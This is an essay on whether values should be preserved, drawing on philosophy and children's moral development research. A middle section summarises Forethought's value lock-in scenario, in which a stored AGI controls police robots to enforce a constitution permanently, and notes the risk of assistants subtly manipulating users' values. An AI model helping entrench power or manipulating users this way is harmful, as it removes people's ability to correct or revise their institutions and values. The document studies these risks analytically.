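If Karin had to choose now, she would comfort her mother, so her best score is 6. She could do that in at least two ways, by saying "later" or by getting her mother to talk about him. Karin has never compared the two, and if she acted without further thought she would be equally likely to do either. She does not know what she would conclude if she did compare them, but she can list some possible conclusions.

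| What Karin might conclude | Chance | Say "later" | Talk about him | Average of the two | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They are equally good | 1/2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| The lie is worse than she thought | 1/4 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Talking about him is a great comfort | 1/4 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 9 |

London and Mohseni's refinement reflection principle requires her present score for the coarse option to equal the score she expects it to have after she has thought about it. If she expected the option to look better after reflection, she should already have given it a higher score. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the later scores of the two finer options, and *q* is the chance that she would carry out the coarse option in the first way, then her present score must equal the expected value of *q*·*u*₁ + (1 − *q*)·*u*₂. Karin's present score of 6 meets the requirement because half of 6, a quarter of 5 and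 a quarter of 7 add up to 6.

Karin's expected best score after reflection is half of 6, a quarter of 8 and a quarter of 9, or 7.25, so she expects to gain 1.25 by thinking first. She gains because she can pick the better version of the coarse option instead of accepting whichever one she happened to carry out, not because she likes the option more on average. The proof uses the fact that the larger of two numbers is never below their weighted average and is above it whenever they differ. The expected gain is therefore positive as long as she thinks the two versions might differ in value.

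This result assumes that reflection involves no loss, but Karin's mother is waiting for an answer. London and Mohseni prove a second result for the case in which each round of refinement brings the same fixed loss and a smaller expected gain than the last. A person should continue until the expected gain falls below the loss. If each round loses Karin 0.5, and a second round about which memories to bring up would gain her only 0.3, she should refine once and then speak. They leave losses that vary unpredictably for later work.

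Karin may object that she can't put kindness and honesty on one scale. If she scores the options separately on each value, refinement may uncover an option that is at least as good as every other on both and better on one. She could then choose it without weighing kindness against honesty. London and Mohseni also prove that this has some chance of happening as long as her expectations allow for it, which they consider a mild condition.

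The condition is less mild in Karin's case. She now thinks that misleading silence is dishonest, and if she gets her mother talking about him, her mother will still believe that he is alive. Every answer either leaves that belief in place, which falls short on honesty, or corrects it, which is likely to hurt her mother. If Karin is sure of this, the condition fails and the theorem does not help her. Talking about him may still be more honest and less hurtful than saying "later".

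London and Mohseni conclude that people should treat their present values as provisional hypotheses and refine them before maximising. This is close to the view that only a practice of revision lasts. But they model only cases in which someone specifies more precisely what they already endorse. They have to exclude transformative experiences, such as becoming a vampire. A person who finds blood disgusting, and knows that vampires love it, expects to rate the vampire's life far higher after the change than before. This violates the reflection principle, so the theorem doesn't apply.

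The principle also does not guarantee that reflection leads everyone to the same values. At 25, Karin gave family 50 points, and she would finish with 98 or 2 depending on whether she read her father's diary before or after learning about the firm. If she thought each order equally likely, her expected final weight would still be 50, so she could satisfy the principle without knowing which weight she would end up with.

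### A practice of revision is learned too

The sceptic can apply the original argument to the practice of revising values too. Karin learned to reflect as haphazardly as she learned everything else. She consults her brother because he was there when she was growing up. At the office she learned to settle questions quickly and by the numbers, and at 25 she would have decided whether a silence was acceptable by asking what other agents do. So she may have different ways of revising her values at work and at home, and these may conflict. The German, Dutch and Australian surveys measured what people value, not how they revise their values, so they provide no evidence that Karin's practice is steadier than her values.

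The practice may also not be based on reasons. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that people choose their most basic standards of morality, logic and rationality freely and without appeal to reasons. If she was right, Karin could replace her whole way of reflecting without making a mistake by any standard she still accepted afterwards.

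Defenders can answer the charge that a practice must stay fixed to last. They can say that it survives as long as each change follows the rules in force at the time, as a constitution does when people amend its rules for making amendments. However, a series of permitted changes can lead almost anywhere. Karin might decide on reflection to consult her brother less, then to trust her first impressions, and finally to stop reflecting. Each step could follow the rules she had at the time, but nothing would be left of the practice at the end.

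A more promising reply is to preserve only a few features of a person's way of revising values. Karin should keep hearing from people who disagree with her, for example, and be able to reverse a decision. Ullmann-Margalit recommended something like the second. She thought people facing choices too large for rational calculation could still act reasonably by avoiding sudden breaks and points of no return, as when a couple live together before they marry. Features like these could well last a lifetime. But millions of people share them, so preserving only these would keep very little that is particular to Karin.

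### When the practice leads somewhere unwelcome

A preserved practice may also produce values that the person who started it would hate. The encyclopedia retells the philosopher Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune. He fears that wealth will change him, and he tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing. Hearing that he had given them up after careful reflection would not comfort him, because he wants to preserve his socialism, not a way of revising his values.

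Institutions carry the same risk. The encyclopedia also reports an argument by Morton about elite universities. Students may arrive with no wish to defend an elite's privileges, but by graduation they can belong to that elite and want to protect it. If the founders of such a college had wanted to open up society and trusted free inquiry to keep their successors faithful to that aim, the classes and debates might continue for a century while the graduates came to want the opposite.

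One answer is that the founders should accept this. Someone who sincerely asks a question has to be ready for an answer they dislike, and a founder who would overrule every unwelcome result never trusted the practice. This answer is convincing when the change comes from learning something. If Karin had foreseen at 25 that she would one day be ashamed of her best sales, she might have been annoyed, but she would have had some reason to think that her older self knew better. The answer is weaker for the Russian, who expects money rather than arguments to change his mind. Callard avoids this difficulty by assuming that every change she discusses is for the better. Anyone who wants to preserve a practice has to tell improvement from decay, which requires an account of when a change of values is legitimate.

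Founders could instead place some values beyond revision. Karin might want her practice to govern nearly everything, but not whether she cares about her brother. Most people probably want this. It is also a concession, because protecting Karin's love for her brother from her later reflection means preserving a value as she now holds it.

A practice also needs somebody to carry it on, and if Karin develops dementia in old age, as her mother did, she may no longer be able to. Her daughter could then keep to the last values Karin reached, or go on revising them as Karin used to, by talking to Karin's brother and waiting until nobody is angry. In the second case the practice would continue, but the daughter would be making the decisions.

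### Help with keeping the values one endorses

Some AI researchers want to build systems that support people in revising their own values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI assistants called value-stewardship agents, which would help people hold on to the values they endorse on reflection and avoid value collapse, in which someone drifts from rich values towards thin targets that are easy to measure. If a user said they wanted to live healthily, the assistant would ask what they care about in health, which might be joy in movement rather than better blood test results. Such an assistant might have noticed that Karin, at 25, talked about success but looked only at her position in the sales table.

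To do this, an assistant needs a way to tell growth from drift. Edelman and colleagues draw on philosophers who judge a new value from the point of view of the person who holds it. The new value may be an improvement because it corrects an error or omission in the old one, as Karin's wider idea of honesty did, or because it is more comprehensive than two values that conflict. Respect for the people one is talking to, for instance, might explain when honesty should come first and when tact should. Someone who agrees with Bernard Williams will suspect that this leaves the conflict unresolved, since Karin would still have to ask whether respect for her mother requires the truth or a kind evasion.

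They also describe Moral Graph Elicitation, a method that a team including their co-author Oliver Klingefjord tested on a representative sample of Americans. A language model interviewed people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asked what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply. Some who at first wanted to quote the Bible at her came to care about whether she could talk to a mentor with more life experience. Participants then judged whether a person becomes wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation, and the researchers combined these judgments into a map of which values people regard as wiser. Eighty-nine per cent of participants agreed that both the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

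That is impressive agreement on a subject as divisive as abortion. It is evidence that people accept the procedure, but not that the winning values are better or that participants would have reached them without the model's questions. Edelman and colleagues list an open problem: how to tell whether an assistant is giving genuine moral help or subtly manipulating the user. Asking the user won't settle this, because a successfully manipulated user would also endorse the result.

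Callard's account of mentors suggests a partial check. Aspirants need help, but they try to reach the point where they no longer do. If Karin became better at questioning her own sales after a year with such an assistant, even on days when she did not use it, the assistant would have strengthened her practice. It would have taken the practice over if she could no longer decide what she thought of a sale without asking it first.

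## The view that values themselves should not be preserved

If someone asked Karin at 60 what she most wanted preserved, she would probably name her brother, her daughter and a few places rather than her values or her way of revising them. Some philosophers would likewise protect the things people value, while others would protect the freedom of later people to value something else.

### Keeping what is already there

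In *Rescuing conservatism*, the left-wing political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. Michael Otsuka's *Editor's Preface* to a collection of Cohen's writings explains that Cohen wrote the essay in response to a proposal that his Oxford college, All Souls, accept outside funding.

Suppose a town council wants to demolish the swimming baths where Karin raced as a child and build a slightly better pool. Cohen's essay suggests three reasons to hesitate. First, people can value the baths as that particular building, not only for how beautiful or useful they are. Cohen calls this particular value. Second, the baths have personal value for Karin because of her history there. Even an ordinary object can have personal value, like the pencil eraser Cohen was attached to. Third, people should accept some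 things as given rather than try to shape everything to their own aims.

Bader expresses the limits of the bias as a sum in a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the collection that includes the essay. Suppose the baths are worth 60 points, and the bias adds 10 because they already exist. The town should then replace them only with something worth more than 70, so it should turn down a pool worth 65. But if the council builds the pool anyway, the pool gains 10 points for existing and is now worth 75, so the people who were right to oppose it should be glad it was built.

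Bader also asks what the bias implies for bad things. If bad things that exist get a matching penalty, a car park worth −10 might count as −15, and replacing it with one worth −12 would look like an improvement. Once built, the new one would count as −17, so the town would have a reason to replace it with one worth −14, and so on. Bader thinks it more promising to say that existing things have a status people should respect than to give them extra value.

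People also may not need a special bias to justify keeping old buildings. Someone who wants as much value as possible can count the history of the baths as part of their value, and may then find that they are worth more than the new pool. Sass, in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, accepts that this explains many of Cohen's cases, but argues that people can have a stronger reason to preserve a historic building than its value alone would justify, for example out of respect for a shared heritage. The two sides would disagree about the baths only if the new pool were still worth more after the baths' history was counted.

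### Where the reason to preserve comes from

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, distinguishes valuing something from merely believing that it is valuable. Karin may believe that the town's opera house is valuable without caring about it herself. People who value a thing also have emotions about what happens to it, feel that those emotions are deserved, and treat facts about it as reasons to act. Karin values the town's baths, so if they flooded, she would be upset, think she was right to be upset, and see a reason to help pay for repairs.

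Scheffler imagines people learning that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after their own deaths. He expects most of them to be deeply dismayed, which suggests that they care about more than their own experiences. He also expects that few would decide whether to welcome the asteroid by weighing the joy it would end against the suffering. People therefore seem to care about particular people and things, and not only about the best overall result. Scheffler sees something close to a conceptual connection between valuing a thing and wanting it to last. He admits that he is guessing how people would react, but his guesses are plausible.

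Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, compares Cohen's position with Scheffler's and proposes an alternative.

| Position | What people have reason to preserve | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Existential conservatism (Cohen) | existing things that are valuable for their own sake | respect for the thing |
| Attitudinal conservatism (Scheffler) | valuable things that they themselves value | valuing a thing includes seeing reasons to preserve it |
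| Object-affecting conservatism (Nebel) | things worth caring about for their own sake, when lasting is good for them | concern for the good of the thing |

Nebel thinks Cohen's principle covers too much. Nobody has a reason to make a sandcastle last for ever, or to hold on to a pleasant sensation when a better one is available. The principle also seems wrong about what to do after a loss. If All Souls became a Christian rock label and hosted children's birthday parties, the principle would favour keeping the new version, though Cohen would surely have wanted the old college back.

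Nebel thinks Scheffler's principle covers too little because it gives nobody a reason to save a great painting that no one appreciates or a wilderness that no one has seen. Nebel's own principle can explain these cases, since bulldozing an ecosystem is bad for the ecosystem even if nobody cares about it. A chalk drawing, however, may not benefit from lasting longer than the artist intended. Many people will doubt that anything can be good or bad for a drawing, and Nebel does not insist that it can.

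In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, Quigley (2024) defends a modified version of Scheffler's position. People become attached to familiar things, and losing them hurts. The attachment fades slowly, so Karin might want the town to rebuild the baths a year after demolishing them, but not after thirty years. Quigley also argues that this attachment is worth having, because someone who accepts nothing as given and always looks for improvements will probably be less content than someone who enjoys what they have.

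This seems the most realistic account of why people cling to old buildings, but it does little to help anyone hoping to avoid the instability of values. If Karin's reason to keep the baths comes from her attachment to them, that reason weakens when the attachment does. Her daughter, who learned to swim elsewhere, may have no reason to keep them except to spare her mother pain. On Cohen's or Nebel's account, the baths could be worth keeping even if Karin stopped caring about them.

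### When the reasons change

Karin's reasons for valuing the baths have changed over her life. At seven, she liked winning there. At 25, she noticed that a handsome old building raised prices along the whole street. At 60, she remembers her father holding her up in the shallow end. The building stayed the same, so a building can outlast people's reasons for valuing it, as long as somebody at each stage has some reason not to demolish it.

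Languages depend more on people's reasons, because a living language needs speakers. Suppose Karin's grandparents spoke a regional language because everyone around them did, and her daughter learns it at evening classes out of pride in the region. The language survives for a new reason. But if nobody had any reason to speak it, only dictionaries and recordings would remain. New reasons can also change the language, since people who learn it at evening classes may learn the songs but not the words for farm tools.

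A friendship can survive some changes in why the friends value each other, but not all. Karin and a friend may have become close through swimming together and stayed close because they helped each other through bad years. If the friend came to value Karin only for her business contacts, they might still meet every week, but they would no longer be friends. Friends have to care about each other, so preserving a friendship requires preserving some of what the friends value. The proposal to preserve things instead of values therefore works well for buildings but badly for relationships, which most people care about more.

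Traditions raise the same difficulty. Scheffler describes them as practices organised to preserve what people value for longer than a single life. People who take part in a tradition can see themselves as looking after values that their successors will share, and they preserve what they value by passing those values on.

A critic could add that a thing loses its point when nobody values it. Nebel's example of the unappreciated painting is a partial reply, because such a painting can still be worth saving. People may also come to admire it later, which they could not do if someone had destroyed it. The chance of later admirers is a good reason to store a painting, since storage is cheap, but a weaker reason to heat an empty pool for fifty years.

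Somebody also has to choose what to keep, and can only use present values to choose. If Karin had to choose between paying for the baths and paying for her mother's nursing, her values would conflict again. But people with conflicting values often agree that something is worth keeping. Karin would have voted to save the baths at seven, at 25 and at 60, and nobody would have needed to decide which of her reasons was right.

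### Parents who could press a button

Cohen's idea of accepting the given could also apply to children. A parent who takes it seriously will not try to control everything a child comes to value. In an essay published by Ethical Systems, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives two reasons why parents should not press a button that would make a child keep their values for life.

One reason not to preserve values themselves is moral progress. Schwitzgebel thinks children's values are often better than their parents'. If people gain moral insight through free inquiry and open discussion, each generation can keep what its elders got right and correct some of their mistakes.

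Parents who think that morals are getting worse will not find this convincing. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel raised a related worry with the philosopher Will MacAskill, that if moral change is a random walk and people today happen to have been lucky, a thousand years of free debate might make their values worse. MacAskill replied that moral change is not generally random, because the best arguments influence what people believe, though he called this a weak force. If he is right, parents can have only modest hope that any particular child will improve on their values.

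Schwitzgebel's other reason is autonomy, which does not depend on progress. Part of being an autonomous adult is discovering one's own values and acting on them, even if they are no better than one's parents'. Schwitzgebel accepts that, even without a button, parents shape their children's values, along with culture and the children's natural tendencies. But ordinary influence leaves room for disagreement. Karin can teach her daughter that silence can deceive, and her daughter can later decide that her mother was too scrupulous.

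Schwitzgebel applies the example to AI. Human values include prejudice and a willingness to damage the environment for short-term gain, so he thinks people should want a superintelligent AI to have good values rather than human ones. Since nobody can settle which values are good, he suggests giving such systems some freedom to develop their own. The comparison with children is weaker here because a child shares many natural tendencies with its parents and has limited power to do harm, while a superintelligent AI may differ in both respects.

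### How values could last for a very long time

Schwitzgebel's button would lock in one child's values. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) discusses lock-in for a whole civilisation, using a definition by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under this definition, lock-in occurs when powerful people and institutions that could have ended up with many different values all hold values from a much smaller range, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values outside it. A locked-in society can still change a great deal, for example by going through booms and busts in a cycle it never leaves.

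Forethought argues that the history of changing values does not show that lock-in is unlikely, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles. In the past, rulers died, could not determine what the next generation would value, and could not build institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can, might remove all these obstacles. A dominant power that wanted to keep a constitution in force indefinitely could take the following steps.

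1. Build an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. Give the AGI the power to do so, for example by designing all military and police robots to obey the constitution.
3. Store copies of the AGI in several places, in case someone destroys one.
4. Reload the original AGI to check that later versions still have the same goal.

Forethought compares the last step to raising the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask them about the US Constitution, instead of leaving its interpretation to the Supreme Court.

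Other mechanisms work by changing people. A dictator who did not age, or who could run as a digital copy, would never have to hand over power. Rulers could also design subjects who would never want to rebel, and would then not need to spy on them. Designing people could cause lock-in even without a dictator. Forethought suggests that moral progress may depend on new generations whose moral views nobody has fixed in advance, so parents who could choose their children's values might end it.

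People might also change themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill, 2025) describes a religious believer who uses future technology to make their faith much harder to shake, then modifies their children's beliefs as well. Schwitzgebel's button would be real for those children. The paper also describes treaties that automated armies would keep enforcing even if both governments came to regret them.

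The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), doubts that immortality would keep values stable, because firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely and their values often change greatly. This is a fair objection to relying on immortality alone. But the owners of a stored AGI could run an exact copy of it and ask for a ruling, which no firm can do with its founder.

Even an exact copy of a person would have gaps in its values. If somebody asked a copy of Karin at 25 about a kind of family that did not exist in her day, the copy would have to form a new attitude, and its decision could stay in force for centuries. So if the sceptic is right that people's values are partial and contradictory, there is another reason to avoid lock-in, because it could make permanent many decisions that the original person never made.

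### Openness as one more value

In the book that Hanson was reviewing, MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox": people who want to keep the future open have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. His suggestions include free speech and international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous. He fears that without such protections, the ideologies that produce the greatest military power could suppress the rest.

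Hanson replies that any authority strong enough to enforce these rules might itself cause lock-in. The objection is serious because the authority would need power over every country. Forethought lists commitments that are explicitly temporary among the ways to keep options open, and an expiry date would limit the damage if the authority went wrong. But somebody would still have to make sure it gave up its power on time.

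Free people can also choose to end freedom. Suppose Karin's daughter grows up free, converts to a strict faith, and presses the button on her own child. If Karin's principle was only that she should not control her daughter, she kept to it, but it protected only one generation. If she wanted every generation to be free, she needed to pass on at least one value, respect for the freedom of one's children.

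Defenders of openness can reply that people who leave a question open can still settle it later, but may never be able to reopen it once they lock in an answer. Anyone unsure of their values therefore has a reason to favour openness, even if they do not value freedom for its own sake. The reply is less persuasive to people who are sure, such as Parfit's young Russian, who was certain of his socialism and did not want his older, richer self to be free to abandon it.

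Preserving things can also conflict with leaving successors free. If the town protects the baths by law, later residents cannot use the site for anything else, but demolishing the baths would take away their choice to swim there. A protection order that later residents can lift leaves them the most choice, although the baths may not survive if they lift it.

The sceptical argument still partly applies to a commitment to openness, because respect for others' freedom, like a practice of revising values, has gaps and conflicts. Suppose Karin's adult daughter wants a treatment that would make her own faith unshakeable, and asks Karin to pay for it. If Karin refuses, she obstructs what her daughter wants now, but if she agrees, she helps take away her daughter's freedom to change her mind later.

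A rule can be more definite than the values of the people who support it. The rule "Nobody may make another person's values impossible to change" is clear enough to write down and enforce, though it does not settle what Karin should do about the treatment. People could support it for different and even conflicting reasons, just as Karin had different reasons at different ages to save the baths. They would not need to agree about honesty, loyalty or success, but they would still have to care enough about the rule to enforce it. The sceptic could therefore still object, but would have to show that people cannot sustain even this much agreement.

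## How children come to have values

The case against preserving values starts with how children form them. If people's values always form in a partial, overlapping and contradictory way, Karin may never have had one consistent set for her daughter to preserve. For almost a century, psychologists have studied how children think about right and wrong, and their main theories differ on whether moral development ends in a single system.

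### Theories of moral development

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget played marbles with children and asked them where the rules came from. In *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), he concluded that young children think adults have fixed the rules for good, while children from about age ten see the rules as agreements that the players can change. He also told them about a boy who accidentally breaks fifteen cups and another who breaks one cup while sneaking jam. Younger children often thought the first boy was naughtier because he had done more damage, while older ones considered what each boy had meant to do. Piaget believed that the two outlooks could coexist in a child for years, but that the later one gradually took over as children learned to cooperate as equals.

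Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist, expanded this into six stages. He asked people whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug he cannot afford that might save his dying wife, and was more interested in their reasons than their answers. He grouped the stages into three levels, as Gasser, Dammert and Murphy (2022) describe in *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction*. People reason first about punishment and their own interests, then about the law and what others expect of them, and finally about principles they have adopted for themselves.

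Kohlberg thought that everybody goes through the stages in the same order and that each new stage reorganises a person's moral thinking as a whole, so someone who completed them would have a single system. But he found so few people at the sixth stage that he dropped it from his scoring manual, and many adults never reach the third level. The stages also describe only how people reason about justice, so someone at the top could still be unsure whether to see a client or go to their father's birthday.

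Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, argued in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that his scheme recognised only one kind of moral concern. She compared the answers of two eleven-year-olds. Jake said Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than money. Amy worried that if Heinz went to prison, his wife might fall ill again with nobody to look after her, and she thought the couple should talk to the chemist and find another way to pay. Kohlberg's scoring put Amy below Jake, but Gilligan thought Amy was answering a different question, about how to look after everyone involved.

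Gilligan later compared justice and care to a drawing that people can see as a duck or as a rabbit, but not as both at once. On this account, a mature person can look at a problem either way, but the two views never merge. When Karin's mother asks who broke the window, Karin can think about what is fair to the neighbour or about what will happen between her and her brother if she names him.

Gilligan also associated care with women, but when Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde combined the results of many studies in 2000, they found only small differences between the sexes. Most people use both kinds of reasoning, which fits the idea that one person can have two moral outlooks.

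Elliot Turiel, Larry Nucci and Judith Smetana developed social domain theory, in which children distinguish three kinds of concern from an early age. Moral concerns are about harm, fairness and rights, conventional concerns are about a group's rules, and personal concerns are about matters that are nobody else's business. Gasser and colleagues report that more than 100 studies support an early capacity for moral judgment. Three-year-olds think it is wrong to hit someone even if the teacher allows it and no rule forbids it. But children think it is fine to call a teacher by her first name if she agrees, and they don't accept that adults may choose their friends for them.

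These findings count heavily against Kohlberg's claim that young children cannot distinguish right and wrong from what adults punish. He may have missed their abilities because he asked about situations far from their own lives. But social domain theorists don't think three-year-olds are morally mature. They expect children to keep several kinds of concern into adulthood, while coming to understand each kind better and to weigh them more skilfully when they conflict.

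The improvement may not be steady. In American studies, younger children and older teenagers mostly put moral concerns before personal ones when the two conflicted, but nearly half of those aged about 14 put personal freedom first. *Moral Judgment Among Chinese Urban and Rural Students* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same U-shaped pattern among 605 students aged 11 to 17. It described 27 situations in which someone might hit another person, keep money that a stranger had dropped, or refuse to help. On average, 87 per cent of the students thought it was wrong to keep the money, and this varied little between situations. Their judgments of hitting depended much more on whether the person was acting in self-defence and how the other person had behaved.

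Ye and colleagues conclude that ninth graders tend to defend their personal freedom, as the theory predicts. Their study gives modest support for the U shape. It covered only the seventh to ninth grades, so it could show a dip but not a later recovery. For judgments of hitting, grade had no significant effect by itself, and its effect differed between city and rural students.

Piaget and Kohlberg were also partly right about young children. Sengsavang, Willemsen and Krettenauer (2015), in *Why be moral?*, asked 195 Canadian children aged 4 to 12 why they would want to do kind things and avoid unkind ones. On average, the children mentioned other people's needs in about two of their five answers about kindness, but in only about 1.3 of their five answers about hitting, stealing and similar acts. They mentioned rules about twice as often, and consequences for themselves almost four times as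 often, when explaining why they would avoid harm as when explaining why they would help. The same child may therefore help a friend out of sympathy and refrain from stealing out of fear. Theories that describe a single moral outlook at each age don't account well for this.

### Do infants prefer helpers?

If children were born with a moral preference, their values would have a more definite starting point than the fragments they learn from adults. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that was trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When offered both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

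Other laboratories have struggled to reproduce this. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) used animated versions of the scenes and took detailed advice from Hamlin. Of their 32 infants, 16 reached for the helper, exactly the number expected by chance. In *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, by far the largest test, 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants and analysed the results of 567, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. About 49 per cent chose the helper, so the study found no preference.

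The result doesn't rule out a preference in other situations or at a later age. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) showed 24 infants a different scene over video calls, in which a toy bear drops its ball and one rabbit returns it while another runs off with it. Twenty-two infants looked longer at the helper. Woo and colleagues also report that analyses combining many earlier studies, including failures, still support a preference for helpers. This is a reasonable case for keeping the question open, but the new study's sample of 24 is too small to outweigh the evidence from 567 infants on whether the original result was reliable.

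Even infants who seem to prefer helpers have trouble with mixed behaviour. In another experiment, one rabbit behaved the same way four times and then did the opposite once, while the other never changed. By one measure, the 48 infants looked longer on average at the rabbit that had helped more, but only 27 did so. They didn't look noticeably longer when the rabbit changed its behaviour, so they may have missed the change. When the opposite act came first, they showed no preference.

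An infant who likes a helpful rabbit also doesn't yet value helpfulness the way Karin values honesty, which she tries to practise herself. At most, the experiments show an early liking from which such a value could develop.

### Knowing what is fair and keeping the stickers

By the age of three, children can state a norm of fairness that they do not follow. Smith, Blake and Harris (2013), in *I Should but I Won't*, gave 102 children aged three to eight four stickers each. Some chose how many, if any, to give to another child who would visit later, and others said how many they ought to give. Children of all ages thought that they and others should share equally, but only the seven- and eight-year-olds did so.

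Smith and colleagues tested three explanations for why younger children shared less than older ones: they thought the sharing norm applied only to other people, they expected others to be selfish, or they meant to share but lacked the self-control. The younger children said that the norm applied to them too, and they predicted that another child had shared equally with them. To measure self-control, the researchers had children say "night" when they saw a picture of the sun, and follow a toy bear's instructions while ignoring a dragon's. Differences in self-control did not explain why older children shared more. In a second study, children aged three to six correctly predicted that they would favour themselves. If they had been trying to share and failing, they would probably have expected to share more.

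The remaining explanation is that children learn what fairness requires several years before they give it much weight when being fair means giving something up. This is good evidence that their values are partly formed, but weaker evidence that those values contradict each other, because a child can care a little about fairness and a lot about stickers. *Distributive fairness during the transition to adolescence* puts the end of this gap at about age eight to ten and attributes the gap mainly to young children's wish to have more than others.

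What adults say to a child can also affect which concern the child acts on. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* reports that in an experiment, German children aged six to nine were more likely to share when adults told them to share as they thought they should than when told to share as they wished. A researcher who used only one of these instructions could easily have mistaken the result for the children's settled view.

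Children's moral commitments can also conflict with one another, even when no selfish desire is involved. *Children Cheat to Return a Favor* reports that children as young as five sometimes put returning a favour before honesty, breaking a rule they otherwise approve of. If Karin's brother had ever covered for her, she faced much the same problem over the window.

Children's general priorities predict only a small part of what they do. Twito, Israel and colleagues (2019), in *The Motivational Aspect of Children's Delayed Gratification*, had 205 seven-year-old Israeli twins sort 20 pictures by importance. One showed a child in a cycle helmet, with the caption "to be safe", and another showed a winner on a podium. The children then played a computer game in which they chose between some gems at once and twice as many later. Those who cared more about achievement and power waited slightly more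 often (a correlation of 0.13), while those who cared more about security, conformity and tradition waited slightly less often (−0.15).

These correlations are weak, although three choices in a game are a crude measure of behavior. The children's values were still structured much like those of adults. A child can therefore have orderly priorities when sorting pictures and still do many things that can't be predicted from those priorities.

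### Changing the reasons instead of the conduct

Children may close the gap between what they think and what they do by sharing more, but people can also close such a gap by finding reasons for what they already do. McGuire, Bagus and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age*, asked 289 people in Britain whether it was okay to eat animals, and why. The table gives the percentages in each age group, with answers of "a bit okay" or "a bit not okay" classed as ambivalent.

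| | Okay | Ambivalent | Not okay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children (9–11) | 39 | 41 | 20 |
| Adolescents (12–17) | 70 | 24 | 7 |
| Adults (19–78) | 56 | 27 | 18 |

Adolescents and adults were more likely than children to say that eating meat is natural or necessary, or that humane slaughter makes it acceptable, and less likely to appeal to animal welfare. McGuire and colleagues suggest that some people stop seeing meat as a moral question and start seeing it as a matter of convention, which social domain theory treats as a separate domain.

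One explanation is that people feel uncomfortable if they care about animals and also eat them. Young children may feel little of this discomfort because they know little about where meat comes from, and parents are reluctant to tell them. Teenagers who find out can either eat less meat or find an argument that eating it is acceptable.

Somebody who takes the second course may end up with more consistent views than an undecided ten-year-old, but they get there by dropping a concern, and few people who care about animals would call that moral growth. So even if Karin's values fit together better at 25 than at seven, she may not have worked out what her earlier values required. She might instead have persuaded herself that buyers' misunderstandings were normal in her trade.

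Some of the differences between age groups may be differences between generations, because McGuire and colleagues questioned different people at each age. They also recruited the adults online and the younger participants through schools. Adolescents were more favourable to eating meat than adults were, so the figures do not suggest a steady change throughout life. About a third of the participants gave reasons on both sides, which suggests that many people never settle the conflict.

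### Incoherence and later change

Researchers need to follow the same children over time to find out whether disorder in their values leads to change. In *Value incoherence precedes value change*, Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024) combined 13 longitudinal samples totalling 7,126 children and adolescents. The samples came from seven cultural groups: Australians, Italians, Poles, Portuguese, Swiss, and Jewish and Palestinian citizens of Israel. The youngest were about six at the start and the oldest were in their teens. Participants reported their values two to six times, at intervals of three months to two years.

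The researchers measured structural incoherence, which is how poorly a child's values fit a map of how values usually go together, and compared it with later change.

1. They placed the ten values as points on a flat map and added a point for each child. A child's point should be close to the values that the child rated highly and far from the ones the child rated low.
2. For each child, they calculated how badly the distances on the map matched the child's actual ratings. They call the result coefficient *K*. The higher it is, the worse the fit.
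3. They measured how much the child's ratings changed afterwards, using both the largest change in any single value and the variance of the changes across all ten.
4. They correlated misfit with change in each sample, and then pooled the correlations.

The researchers drew two maps of the values for each sample. They placed the values on the first map using the answers of all the children in the sample, and on the second in the positions that Schwartz's theory gives them.

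Suppose Karin, who is seven, badly wants to win races but doesn't want to tell anyone what to do. Achievement and power are neighbours on the circle, so her point cannot be very close to one and very far from the other. She will get a high misfit score, although wanting to win without wanting to be in charge is not contradictory.

Children with higher misfit scores tended to change more. Daniel and colleagues calculated 88 correlations between misfit and later change, of which 80 were positive and statistically significant and none was significantly negative. The pooled correlations were 0.29 to 0.40 for misfit with the peers' pattern and 0.15 to 0.20 for misfit with the theoretical circle. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in children's change that misfit accounts for, which is about 2 to 16 per cent.

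The peers' pattern may predict change better because children adjust to the people around them. In many samples, achievement was closer to conformity and tradition than to power, perhaps because schools reward obedience as well as good work. A child who wants top marks but ignores the rules would then differ from classmates, and might change to fit in. Daniel and colleagues also consider the possibility that children feel uneasy about disordered values or find them hard to act on. Their data cannot show which explanation is correct.

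Change could also cause incoherence. Suppose that at 14 Karin begins to care much more about her independence, but obedience to her parents matters to her as much as before. She now rates two opposing values highly. A year later, obedience matters less to her. A researcher who first met her at 14 would find incoherence followed by change, although the change had begun before the incoherence.

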